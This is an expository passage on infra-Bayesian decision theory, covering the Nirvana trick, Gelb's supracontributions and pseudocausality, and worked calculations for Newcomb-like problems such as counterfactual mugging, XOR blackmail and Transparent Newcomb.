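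When choices repeat, the agent has more policies to choose from. Suppose it can bet $1 at even odds, up to 10,000 times, that the next bit in a sequence will be 1. The first hypothesis allows any sequence. Under the second, each bit is 1 with probability at least 0.6, whatever came before. Betting every time would gain at least $2,000 on average if the second hypothesis is true, but could lose $10,000 under the first. A more sensible policy is to bet until the agent is $100 behind and then stop. This risks only $100 under the first hypothesis and gains nearly $2,000 or more on average under the second, because a bettor with such an edge will almost never fall $100 behind. The agent prefers this policy to never betting if the second hypothesis has a weight above about 5%.

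So how cautious the agent is depends on its hypotheses and their weights. This answers the objection that the worst-case rule always leads to timid choices, but it makes the agent's behavior depend heavily on how the designer chooses the prior. If all the hypotheses are very broad, the agent will still turn down the ticket.

The agent looks at the worst case, rather than the best case or something in between, because this gives it a guarantee. If the world has the property that a hypothesis describes, the agent can count on at least the worst-case value. An optimistic rule provides no such lower bound.

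Some infradistributions are harder to interpret as beliefs about the world. Suppose an agent has 50 cents and can stake any part of it at even odds on outcome A or outcome B. With a credal set, it is always optimal to stake either everything or nothing. But an infradistribution can have as its corners certainty of A with a scale factor of 3 and certainty of B with a scale factor of 1. Staking x dollars on B is then worth the lower of 3(0.5 − x) and 0.5 + x, which is highest at x = 0.25, where both equal 0.75, so the agent bets half its money. This looks like ordinary risk aversion, and it is not obvious what fact about A and B the scale factor of 3 could represent.

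One can read the scale factor as weakening a guarantee. A credal set guarantees the same minimum for every distribution inside it and nothing for those outside. Here the value of 0.75 guarantees at least 75 cents if B happens but only a third of that, 25 cents, if A happens. This reading makes sense of the mathematics but doesn't explain how a designer would know that 3 was the right scale factor.

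### Weighting the distributions by how well they predict

Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, respond differently to the failure of separate conditioning, by giving each distribution a weight between 0 and 1. After an observation, they condition each distribution and multiply its weight by the probability it gave to that observation, then rescale so that the largest weight is 1. Distributions that keep predicting badly therefore lose influence.

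They also replace the worst-case reward with regret. They define an option's regret as how much less reward it gives than the best available option would have given in the same outcome. The agent chooses the option whose highest weighted expected regret is lowest. This makes the agent more willing to buy the $1 ticket, because buying it can cause an expected regret of at most $1, while refusing it could cause one of over $600,000.

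The rule also keeps the agent's plan in the original urn problem. Before the draw, betting on red has an expected regret of β, which could be as high as 2/3, and betting on black has an expected regret of 1/3. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, each distribution has a weight of 1/3 + β. This weight cancels the denominator introduced by conditioning, so the weighted regrets are again β and 1/3, and the agent still bets on black.

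But this works because yellow causes no regret under either bet. Add a third bet that pays 2 on yellow and nothing otherwise, so that the other two bets each have a regret of 1 if the ball is yellow:

| Bet | Highest expected regret before the draw | Highest weighted regret after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Black | 1 | 1/3 |
| Yellow only | 1 | 1 |

The agent now bets on red in advance and wants to switch to black after the draw. An infra-Bayesian agent offered the same three bets chooses black and stays with it. Halpern and Leung's weights serve the same purpose as the scale factor in an a-measure, but their rule lacks a constant that preserves what the agent stood to gain or lose on yellow.

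## How a learner can represent a predictor

To pay in counterfactual mugging, an infra-Bayesian agent needs a hypothesis that leaves Omega's forecast open but still ties the forecast to what the agent does. The agent can't get this hypothesis by modelling how Omega works, since Omega may be running a simulation of the agent. Kosoy and Appel instead list the forecasts Omega could make, without describing how Omega makes them.

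### The Nirvana trick

They build the hypothesis in three steps:

1. For each policy the predictor might foresee, write an environment with that forecast built in. Newcomb's problem needs two environments, one where box B is full and one where it is empty.
2. Put all these environments in one set, with no probabilities attached. The agent's belief then leaves open which of them is real.
3. Add a rule to every environment: if the agent ever acts differently from the forecast, it gets the best possible outcome. Kosoy and Appel call this outcome *Nirvana*.

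Each environment is then an ordinary one that reacts only to the agent's actions. The table shows what happens in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor.

| Policy | Predictor foresees one box | Predictor foresees two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy, the imaginary opponent who picks the worst member of the set, never picks an environment that would send the agent to Nirvana. Murphy instead picks the environment where the prediction matches the agent's choice. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, and takes one.

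Without the third step, taking one box could yield nothing, because the box might be empty, while taking both guarantees at least $1,000. An agent following the worst-case rule would therefore take both.

An EDT agent that is certain the forecast is right makes the same comparison, but it differs from an agent with this encoding when the agents observe something before choosing. The EDT agent pays in XOR blackmail and refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, while the agent with this encoding does the opposite in both.

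### How good Nirvana has to be

Kosoy and Appel's first full treatment gave Nirvana infinite reward, so Murphy avoids any environment in which the agent has even a tiny chance of contradicting the forecast.

Infinite reward, however, complicates both updating and combining hypotheses. If a branch that the agent has ruled out contains Nirvana, the constant that stores the branch's value becomes infinite, so the agent has to discard such cases before it updates. To combine several hypotheses in a prior, the agent has to remove Nirvana from each, combine them, and then add it back.

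The second version gives the agent the maximum ordinary reward at every step from then on. Appel considers this mathematically cleaner and a better fit with learning theory, but it deters Murphy less. It can fail to rule out a wrong forecast if the agent is very unlikely to get a chance to contradict the forecast, or will only get one far in the future.

Suppose Omega plays the mugging once with a coin that lands tails 1% of the time. If the agent would pay and Omega predicts this, the agent earns 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $100 = $9,899 on average. If Omega wrongly predicts a refusal, the agent gets nothing on heads, and on tails its payment contradicts the prediction. Murphy avoids the wrong prediction if Nirvana is infinite. But if Nirvana is worth only $10,000, the wrong prediction gives the agent an average of 0.01 × $10,000 = $100, so Murphy chooses it.

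The agent's policy is still to pay, because refusing guarantees it nothing. But it values the game at $100 instead of $9,899, and would accept a sure $200 instead of playing. Wrong forecasts do much less harm to a patient agent when the game is repeated. If Murphy sticks to the wrong forecast, the agent gets $10,000 in every round after the first tails, and the chance of seeing no tails in 500 rounds is below 1%.

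The third version, which Gelb published in 2025, removes the probability of any course of events in which the agent contradicts the forecast, and it has no special outcome. Kosoy had earlier described this as letting the transition vanish instead of sending the agent to Nirvana.

### Why missing probability counts as the best outcome

To make this work, Gelb measures outcomes by *loss* instead of reward. Loss runs from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, and the agent chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss.

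An expected loss is the sum of each possible loss times its probability. If a course of events with probability 0.3 disappears, its term drops out of the sum and nothing replaces it, which has the same effect as giving it a loss of 0, the best outcome. With rewards instead of losses, the missing term would count as a reward of 0, the worst outcome, and Murphy would seek out contradictions instead of avoiding them.

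This is also a special case of the a-measures that infra-Bayesian agents use. Write θ for weights that add up to less than 1, and let the reward r be 1 − L, where L is the loss. Then

1 − θ(L) = θ(r) + (1 − θ(1)),

where θ(L) is the sum of the losses weighted by θ, and θ(1) is the total weight. The right-hand side is the value of an a-measure with weights θ and a constant equal to the missing weight. So missing weight in the loss version is the same as guaranteed reward in the other.

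Gelb calls such a set of weights a *contribution*. It gives each outcome a weight of at least 0, and the total is at most 1. A *supracontribution* is a set Θ of contributions that meets four conditions:

- It contains the zero contribution, which gives every outcome a weight of 0.
- It is closed.
- It is convex.
- It is downward closed, meaning that if it contains θ, it also contains every contribution that gives no outcome more weight than θ does.

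The expected loss under Θ is the highest one that any of its members gives:

E_Θ[L] = max over θ in Θ of Σₓ θ(x) L(x).

The fourth condition doesn't affect any decision. Lowering a weight can only lower the sum, so the smaller contributions never determine the maximum. They are included, like the extra points in an infradistribution, so that sets that always lead to the same choices become identical.

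The two extremes are ⊤, which contains every contribution and represents complete ignorance, and ⊥, which contains only the zero contribution and represents a contradiction. The expected loss is the loss of the worst outcome under ⊤ and is always 0 under ⊥.

Gelb describes a supracontribution as a *fuzzy* set of distributions, where a distribution can belong to the set to some degree between 0 and 1. In a credal set, by contrast, every distribution belongs fully or not at all. The degree is the largest p for which the supracontribution contains the distribution multiplied by p. A lower degree gives a weaker guarantee. If a policy's worst-case loss is 0.2, its expected loss is at most 0.2 under a distribution that belongs fully, but can be as high as 0.4 under one that belongs to degree 0.5.

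### From a decision problem to a hypothesis

Gelb's construction covers any problem in which a perfect predictor foresees the agent's policy for a fixed number of steps H, called the *horizon*. Each playing of the problem is an *episode*. A *Newcombian problem* consists of a loss function L, which gives each complete episode a loss between 0 and 1, and a function

ν(π, observations so far) = a distribution over the next observation.

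Here π is a deterministic policy for the whole episode. The function doesn't take actions as a separate input, because the policy already determines them. In the mugging, for example:

- At the start, ν gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, whatever the policy.
- After tails, the next observation is a loss of $100 if π pays and no change if π refuses.
- After heads, it is a gain of $10,000 if π pays on tails and no change if π refuses on tails.

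Each policy π, together with the function ν, determines a distribution over complete episodes. The policy with the lowest expected loss under its own distribution is optimal for ν, which is the same as being ex ante optimal.

An agent can't use ν directly as a model of its surroundings, because ν takes policies as input and the agent interacts with the world through actions. Gelb therefore turns ν into a model that takes actions as input. The standard model of an agent that can't see everything is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the world has a state that changes at random depending on the agent's action, and the agent sees an observation that depends on the state. A *supra-POMDP* replaces the probability distributions over the first state and over each next state with supracontributions.

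In the supra-POMDP built from ν, a state consists of the foreseen policy and the observations so far. The agent sees only the latest observation, not the foreseen policy. At the start there are no observations, and Murphy may choose any policy as the foreseen one, or any mixture of policies.

What follows an action depends on which of three cases applies:

1. The action is the one the foreseen policy would take, and the episode is still running. The forecast stays the same, and ν gives the distribution of the next observation.
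2. The action differs from the one the foreseen policy would take, and the episode is still running. The result is ⊥, so all the weight on this course of events disappears.
3. The episode is over. A new one begins, and the forecast could again be any policy.

The third case lets the agent learn over many episodes. In each episode, the predictor makes a new forecast of what the agent would do, given everything the agent has seen in earlier episodes. Gelb measures performance across episodes by the average loss per episode or by a discounted sum.

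Murphy's choices also form a plan, which Gelb calls a *copolicy*. At each step, Murphy picks one contribution from those the model allows. Together, the policy and copolicy determine a weight for every complete history. The agent judges its policy by the highest loss that any copolicy gives.

### Three problems worked through

The table gives each policy's expected loss in one episode, first when the forecast is correct and then when the forecast is for the other policy. The agent judges each policy by the higher of the two losses.

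| Problem | Policy | Correct forecast | Wrong forecast | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | two boxes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR blackmail | pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| | refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| | refuse | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 |

In Newcomb's problem, receiving $1,000,000 has a loss of 0 and receiving $1,000 has a loss of 1. A wrong forecast leads to a contradiction as soon as the agent acts, so all the weight disappears and the expected loss is 0. The outcome where the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000 never occurs in this model.

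In XOR blackmail, the loss is 0 for keeping everything, 0.001 for paying $1,000 and 1 for the $1,000,000 of termite damage. If the blackmailer correctly predicts payment, a letter arrives whenever the house is sound, and the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts a refusal, a letter arrives only when there are termites. Paying then contradicts the prediction, so this 1% case drops out of the calculation. In the other 99%, the house is sound and no letter comes, so the loss is 0.

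Now suppose the agent would refuse. If the blackmailer predicts this correctly, the letter arrives only when the house has termites, and the expected loss is 0.01. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment, the letter arrives when the house is sound, and the agent's refusal removes that 99% of the probability. This leaves the 1% chance of termites without a letter, so the expected loss is again 0.01. The agent therefore prefers to refuse, since a policy of paying would add 0.00099 to the expected loss, or $990.

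In the mugging, winning $10,000 has a loss of 0 and paying $100 has a loss of 1. An unchanged balance lies $10,000 below the best outcome on a scale of $10,100, so its loss is 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. The four figures come about as follows:

- *Would pay, and Omega foresees it.* The agent pays on tails and wins on heads, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
- *Would pay, but Omega foresees a refusal.* On tails, the payment contradicts the forecast and the weight disappears. On heads, the agent gets nothing. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495.
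- *Would refuse, and Omega foresees it.* The agent's balance doesn't change on either side of the coin, so the expected loss is 0.990.
- *Would refuse, but Omega foresees payment.* The refusal removes the tails branch, and on heads the agent wins the prize. The expected loss is 0.

The agent pays because 0.5 is less than 0.990, and the difference of about 0.490 corresponds to $4,950.

The figures for paying are close because a wrong forecast has two opposite effects. It costs the agent the $10,000 prize on heads, but on tails it replaces a payment of $100 with the best outcome, which is worth $10,100 more. With a fair coin, the correct forecast is slightly worse for the agent than the wrong one. If the coin landed tails only 40% of the time, the wrong forecast would be worse, with a loss of 0.594 compared with 0.4 for the correct one. The agent would still pay, since the loss from refusing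 would be 0.990.

### After Omega has asked

All of these figures compare policies before anything has happened, as Gelb does. Whether an agent is updateless depends on what it does once it has seen tails and Omega has asked for the money. The following calculation applies Kosoy and Appel's update rule to Gelb's model of the mugging, but it is not Gelb's own.

The rule keeps the weight of the agent's current branch and stores the expected loss from the other branch as a constant. Tails has a weight of 0.5 under either forecast. If Omega foresaw payment, the agent would have won the prize on heads, so the constant is 0.5 × 0 = 0. If Omega foresaw refusal, the agent would have received nothing on heads, so the constant is 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495. The agent has nothing to decide on heads, so it can calculate both constants without knowing more about its plan.

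| Choice after tails | Omega foresaw payment | Omega foresaw a refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.495 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.495 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

The agent pays, and its figures are the same as before the toss. If it discarded the constants, the worst case would be 0.5 for paying and 0.495 for refusing, so it would refuse.

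The agent pays without doubting that the coin landed tails, whereas an agent that suspects it is a simulation might pay because of that doubt. The weights cover only tails, and heads enters only through the constant. If the predictor had forecast refusal, the agent would have missed the prize on heads. Refusing now would make that forecast consistent with everything the agent does, so Murphy could choose it and count the missed prize against the agent along with the result on tails.

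The same calculation works for XOR blackmail once the letter has arrived. If the blackmailer predicted that the agent would pay, the letter has a weight of 0.99, and the constant is 0.01, which comes from houses that have termites but get no letter. If the blackmailer predicted that the agent would refuse, the letter has a weight of 0.01 and the constant is 0. The worst-case loss is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. An agent holding the letter therefore refuses, while an EDT agent pays.

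### Where the trick comes from

Kosoy and Appel introduced Nirvana to constrain Murphy's choices. Appel later found that Nirvana arises even when no one adds it explicitly.

Appel distinguishes two kinds of hypothesis. A *third-person* hypothesis describes the whole world, including the agent, so the agent's policy is one of the facts it describes. A *first-person* hypothesis takes the agent's policy as an input and returns a belief about what the agent will experience. The natural way to turn a third-person hypothesis into a first-person one is to update it, for each policy π, on the fact "my policy is π".

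The update rule must assign a reward to the histories it rules out. For an ordinary observation, that reward is what the agent's plan would have earned in those histories. But an agent choosing a policy doesn't care what would have happened under another policy, so the reward should be the same for every history ruled out by its choice. When rewards run from 0 to 1, the obvious candidates are 0 and 1.

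For example, suppose a set contains two distributions. The agent has policy π with probability 0.2 under the first and 0.8 under the second, and π's average reward is 0.5 under both.

| Reward for ruled-out histories | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

With a reward of 0, the worst case comes from the first distribution, so the agent judges π by the distribution that made it less likely, which is the opposite of how evidence normally works. With a reward of 1, the worst case comes from the second distribution, which made π more likely, so Appel chooses 1. Every history that conflicts with the agent's policy then counts as the best possible outcome, which is the Nirvana trick. If rewards have no upper limit, the same reasoning gives the infinite version of the trick.

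A similar rule appears in *modal decision theory*, where an agent reasons by proving theorems about its own choice. If the agent can prove that it won't take some action, it treats that action as having the highest possible utility.

The trick can fail if the hypothesis is too confident about what the agent will do. Appel illustrates this with a choice between a left path worth 0.4 and a right path worth 0.5. Rarely, a cosmic ray flips the agent's decision and damages the agent, an outcome worth 0. Suppose the agent's only hypothesis is a single distribution, under which it goes left with probability 0.999 and otherwise goes right because of a cosmic ray. An EDT agent would go left, since going right would be a sign that a ray had hit it.

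With the Nirvana trick, going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006. Going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999, almost all of which is a reward for doing something improbable. The agent goes right. This happens to be the better path, but any other equally improbable action would have looked just as good. Appel gives the example of an agent that launches nuclear weapons because it was nearly certain not to.

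The remedy is to leave the agent's choice open, with a separate distribution for each option. In the first distribution the agent intends to go left, in the second it intends to go right, and in each there is a 0.001 chance that a ray flips the decision. The agent goes right because that path is worth more in the worst case (0.5005, against 0.4006 for left). This is why the encoding of a predictor includes an environment for every policy. If Murphy can always choose an environment where the prediction matches what the agent actually does, the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable.

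The infinite version is much more sensitive to this mistake. If no distribution in the set gives a policy a probability of exactly 1, that policy has infinite value.

### Does the trick add anything?

One reader of an introduction to infra-Bayesianism objected that the trick is artificial. The designer assigns infinite utility to the cases where the forecast is wrong, so the worst-case rule ignores them, and the reader argued that the designer might as well have excluded them by hand. In the reader's view, infra-Bayesianism contributes nothing to solving Newcomb's problem, because it returns the answer that the designer put in. The reader would find the trick more interesting if the infinite utility arose naturally.

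Appel's derivation partly meets that last request. Kosoy replied that the theory doesn't need Nirvana, since the transitions can vanish instead. But neither point answers the complaint that the designer supplies the answer. Whoever writes the supra-POMDP must already know ν, including how the forecast affects the payoffs. Dai's agent has the same problem, because it depends on a ready-made mathematical intuition. Appel conceded that analysing these problems this way is cheating in a sense, because it assumes the agent already has the right hypothesis.

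Kosoy's main argument is that problems with predictors matter as tests for learning agents, and that ordinary reinforcement learners fail many of them. An infra-Bayesian learner only needs to include the supra-POMDP as one hypothesis among many. If that hypothesis is true and the learner achieves low regret, it must learn to take one box, ignore the blackmailer's letter or pay Omega, depending on the problem. Gelb regards the resulting decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage that a learning agent can run it as code. Aryal and colleagues have implemented such an agent for bandit problems and simple Newcomb-like problems.

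This defence seems fair. The theory no longer has to explain why the forecast depends on the policy, but it now has to show that an agent starting from a broad prior can learn this dependence from experience.

The supra-POMDP removes only the histories in which the agent actually does something the forecast excludes, whereas a theorist who can see both the forecast and the agent's policy could delete every environment where they differ. In the mugging, a wrong forecast of refusal keeps its loss of 0.495 because nothing that happens on heads contradicts it. This does no harm, since tails comes up half the time and the agent can then prove the forecast wrong. But in Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, a wrong forecast can keep the agent from ever reaching the situation in which it would have contradicted the forecast.

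## Problems the representation cannot capture

In the full-box version of Transparent Newcomb, Omega fills box B only for agents that would take it alone on seeing it full. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore to leave the $1,000 behind when box B is full, but an agent that uses Gelb's encoding has no reason to do so if Omega is a perfect predictor.

A policy here specifies what to do if box B is empty and what to do if it is full. Let the loss be 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. The table gives each policy's loss under the possible forecasts, then the worst of these losses, then the loss when the forecast is correct.

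| Policy (if empty, if full) | Forecast: one box if full | Forecast: one if empty, two if full | Forecast: two either way | Worst case | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one, one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| one, two | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| two, one | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| two, two | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Murphy always predicts that the agent would take both boxes if box B were full, which leaves box B empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't show that this prediction was wrong. Only its response to an empty box can contradict a prediction. The two policies that take both boxes when B is empty therefore tie for best under this encoding, although their true losses are 0 and 0.999. A learner can have low regret on this hypothesis whatever it would do with a full box, and it learns to expect an empty one.

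The representation fails in the same way on Parfit's hitchhiker if the driver is a perfect judge. If Murphy predicts a refusal, the driver leaves the agent in the desert, where it has no chance to pay, so paying and refusing have the same worst case.

The encoding can still handle transparent boxes in the empty-box version, where Omega leaves box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B empty. The best policy is to take only B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. If Murphy wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B empty, the agent finds B empty and takes only B. This contradicts the prediction, so the encoding picks the right policy.

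Appel gives a rule of thumb for telling these cases apart. A perfect predictor causes no trouble if the agent has to make a bad situation worse so that the situation never arises, as when it refuses to pay the blackmailer. It does cause trouble if the agent has to make a good situation worse so that the situation can arise.

By this rule, the encoding should agree with functional decision theory (FDT) about MacAskill's Bomb, if the forecast is perfect and concerns what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. A forecast of "right" puts the bomb in the left box, and the agent makes that forecast false by taking the left box. So the agent follows FDT in the case where critics find its verdict most absurd, but loses its reason to pay the driver, even though most people find paying the attractive verdict.

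### Pseudocausality

Gelb's name for the missing condition is *pseudocausality*. Write ν_π for the distribution over complete episodes when the agent has policy π and the predictor foresees it correctly. Write supp(ν_π) for the episodes that have positive probability under ν_π, and C_π for all episodes in which the agent's actions agree with π, whatever the observations. A problem ν satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

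if supp(ν_π) ⊆ C_π*, then π is also optimal.

If a policy is worse than π*, it must sometimes lead the agent to do something that π* would not do. A policy that differs from π* only in situations the agent never reaches when following it must therefore be just as good.

Full-box Transparent Newcomb has two optimal policies, and neither can serve as π*:

- *One box either way.* Compare it with taking one box if empty and two if full. That policy only ever produces the episode "B is empty, the agent takes one box and gets nothing". The action agrees with the optimal policy, but the loss is 1.
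- *Two boxes if empty, one if full.* Compare it with always taking both. That policy only ever produces "B is empty, the agent takes both and gets $1,000". Again the action agrees, but the loss is 0.999.

Counterfactual mugging meets the condition because an agent that would refuse to pay sees tails half the time and then refuses, which the optimal policy never does. XOR blackmail and Newcomb's problem with the closed box also meet it.

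Gelb proves that under pseudocausality, the lowest worst-case loss in the encoded problem converges to the lowest true loss as discounting vanishes. If a family of policies, one for each discount rate, becomes optimal for the encoded problem in the same limit, it also becomes optimal for the original problem.

The proof bounds how much weight survives harmful false forecasts. Suppose the agent follows π* and Murphy foresees some other policy. If no weight disappears, π* allows every episode that the foreseen policy would produce. By pseudocausality, the foreseen policy is then also optimal, so the false forecast does no harm. A harmful forecast must therefore lose some weight. Since only finitely many forecasts need checking, the largest fraction of weight that can survive a harmful forecast, ρ, is below 1. After m harmful forecasts, at most ρ^m of the weight is left. Murphy can therefore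 make only a few of them, and a few bad episodes hardly change the average over a long run.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. In a counterfactual mugging whose coin lands tails 1% of the time, ρ is 0.99, because a false prediction that the agent will refuse can be contradicted only when the coin lands tails.

### Predictors that sometimes err

Adding a little noise makes the full-box problem pseudocausal. Suppose Omega still fills box B with probability ε when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B full. If that prediction is false, the agent now has a chance of finding B full and contradicting the prediction by taking only one box.

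The loss scale changes slightly because an agent can now get $1,001,000. That outcome has loss 0, $1,000,000 has loss α ≈ 0.001, and $1,000 has loss β ≈ 0.999. For an agent that takes both boxes if B is empty and one if it is full, each false forecast leaves B empty with probability 1 − ε, so n false forecasts in a row still have weight (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Murphy doesn't have to use a false forecast every time. With k false forecasts in n episodes, the average loss per episode is

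(1 − ε)^k × [kβ + (n − k)α] / n.

The following figures are a calculation from this formula with ε = 0.1, taking the k that hurts the agent most.

| Episodes | Worst number of false forecasts | Worst-case average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.348 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.0039 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.0010 |

An agent that always takes both boxes has a worst-case loss of 0.899 however many episodes there are, because it never contradicts the forecast. In a single episode, this policy ties with taking one box when B is full. With two or more episodes, the agent prefers to take one box when B is full, and with 10,000 episodes Murphy does best by forecasting correctly every time.

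The better the predictor, the longer this takes. If ε is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the agent needs about 10,000 episodes to reduce the worst-case loss to 0.037, which is roughly the loss after 100 episodes in the table. The number of episodes needed grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

Noise in the agent's own actions can also expose a wrong forecast. Appel describes an agent that intends one action but occasionally does the opposite because of a coin toss. Omega forecasts the intention and also foresees the coin. Suppose Omega wrongly thinks the agent intends to take both boxes if B is full. On a round when the coin reverses the agent's choice, Omega expects it to take one box, and so fills box B. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one, which contradicts the forecast of its intention. To detect the error, the agent has to know what it intended to do as well as what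 it did.

### Four kinds of hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel had already met this problem in 2020, in the version of the theory where Nirvana has infinite reward. There, a hypothesis is a *belief function*, which takes a policy and returns a set of a-measures over histories. They distinguish four classes:

- A *causal* hypothesis comes from a set of environments that respond to the agent's actions and never to its policy as a whole. It may include Nirvana.
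- A *pseudocausal* hypothesis has no Nirvana. If an a-measure belongs to the set for one policy, and a second policy would act the same way in every history that has weight, then the a-measure also belongs to the set for the second policy.
- An *acausal* hypothesis has no Nirvana either, but doesn't have to satisfy this condition.
- A *surcausal* hypothesis is like a causal one, except that Nirvana can be possible with an infinitely small probability.

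Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor is acausal. For the policy of always taking both boxes, the belief function returns "B is empty and the agent takes both". The policy of taking both boxes if B is empty and only B if it is full agrees with that history, so pseudocausality would require the same bad outcome for it.

In later work, Appel describes the classes by what a state of the world has to contain. A pseudocausal hypothesis can be a belief about histories alone. The agent's policy matters only because it rules out the histories that contradict it, so the agent influences events by making bad histories inconsistent. An acausal hypothesis also needs the policy in the state. Gelb's states contain a foreseen policy, but only an action can expose a mismatch between that policy and the agent's own.

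Kosoy and Appel prove that the classes come in pairs whose members can be converted into each other. To turn a pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, they add Nirvana at the points where a policy departs from the histories the hypothesis covers. Deleting every a-measure that gives Nirvana any weight then recovers the original hypothesis exactly. So one can leave Nirvana out if it seems artificial, or add it back to think in terms of ordinary environments.

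For acausal hypotheses, infinite reward alone isn't enough to rule out Murphy's false predictions. Suppose Murphy falsely predicts that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the big box full, and the predictor errs with probability ε. For any ε above zero, an agent that would take one box has some chance of reaching Nirvana, so its expected payoff is infinite. At ε = 0 that chance disappears and the agent gets only $1,000, so Murphy can avoid the infinite reward by going to this limit.

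The surcausal version closes the gap by recording which routes to Nirvana are possible separately from their probabilities. At the limit, the route has probability zero but is still recorded as possible, so Murphy still has to avoid it. Acausal and surcausal hypotheses then translate into each other, just as pseudocausal and causal ones do.

This version recovers much more of UDT. Subject to one condition on the distant future, Kosoy and Appel turn any set of environments that respond to the agent's whole policy into an acausal hypothesis. They prove that the agent's best policies are then exactly those with the best worst case over the set. If the set has one member, the agent chooses the policy that UDT would choose, including in Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor.

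Apart from the technical complications of infinite reward, the drawback seems to be that an agent could not observe any consequences of the label "possible". Two hypotheses that differ only in whether a zero-probability event is possible assign the same probabilities to everything the agent will see. The surcausal version can specify what an agent should do if it already holds the right hypothesis, but the agent can't learn from experience which label is correct.

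Some problems fall outside all four classes. The condition on the distant future requires very late changes to a policy to have little effect on what happens now. This allows Omega to fill the box if it foresees one-boxing in each of the next 100 rounds, but not to require one-boxing in every round forever, since a change in round one billion could then empty the box today. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Kosoy and Appel also left out the absent-minded driver, because their agents remember everything they have seen and done.

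### Agents that look for themselves in the world

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) changes what a hypothesis describes. It addresses *naturalized induction*, the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. Learning theory normally draws a fixed boundary between agent and environment, and hypotheses predict what crosses it. The laws of physics don't count as a hypothesis in that setting, because they don't specify what a particular camera will record. The agent needs extra "bridge rules" to connect the laws to the camera's recordings.

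In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives the example of an AI whose camera someone covers with a towel. The AI considers the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black. A physicist would dismiss this because nothing in physics singles out that camera. But "all pixels are black" is a very simple condition on the AI's observations, so a preference for simple hypotheses hardly counts against it.

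A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical universe and about what every program outputs. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the universe runs it. To decide whether the universe runs a program, the agent compares how the world would look for different outputs of the program. If the world would look the same, the agent has no reason to think the program is running. If the two worlds have nothing in common, the program is certainly running, and a partial overlap gives a probability in between. Kosoy and Appel call this calculation the *bridge transform*. For example, a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if the world depends on which hand the agent's program would raise on the input "red room".

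This only works if the agent does not assign exact probabilities to the outputs, which a credal set allows. With an ordinary probability distribution, the bridge transform would imply that nearly every program is always running.

Kosoy calls the formalism updateless because the agent chooses its policy in advance. The formalism also handles the full-box problem better. Kosoy says a physicalist agent would take one box in a straightforward repeated version with a perfect predictor. This is probably because the contents of box B depend on what the agent's program returns on the input "full box". By the test above, the universe then runs the program on that input even if the agent only ever meets empty boxes, so a false forecast still conflicts with the program's output.

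Kosoy also describes two cases where a physicalist agent might depart from UDT:

- The agent presses button A or B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box if and only if the agent would take one box after pressing either button. A UDT agent takes one box. A physicalist agent might take both, because it may regard a version of itself that pressed a button it didn't intend to press as "not really me", and so as unpredictable.
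- The agent sees a red or green light before pressing a button. Omega fills the box if the agent would take one box after green and A, or after green and B, but the light is always red. A UDT agent plans to take one box after green and both after red. A physicalist agent might take both in either case, because seeing green would make it revise all its assumptions about the world.

Physicalism also changes how an agent treats copies of itself. Cooper and colleagues' causal reasoner weights the copies it might be by their expected number. A physicalist agent considers only whether the universe runs its program on a given input. Kosoy defends this by questioning when one computer becomes two. Two servers running an AI in separate rooms seem to be two copies of it, but it is much less clear whether one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors counts as one copy or two.

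Kosoy considers the *monotonicity principle* the strongest objection to the framework. It requires that an agent's loss never go up because the universe runs more computations. If an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green one, then seeing neither must be its worst outcome and seeing both its best, even if it finds green rooms unbearable. For a selfish agent, nothing can be worse than death. In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, someone asked how this could describe people, who can easily imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy answered that she didn't know. A year after publication, she still thought every solution she knew required accepting something strange.

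### How much of UDT this captures

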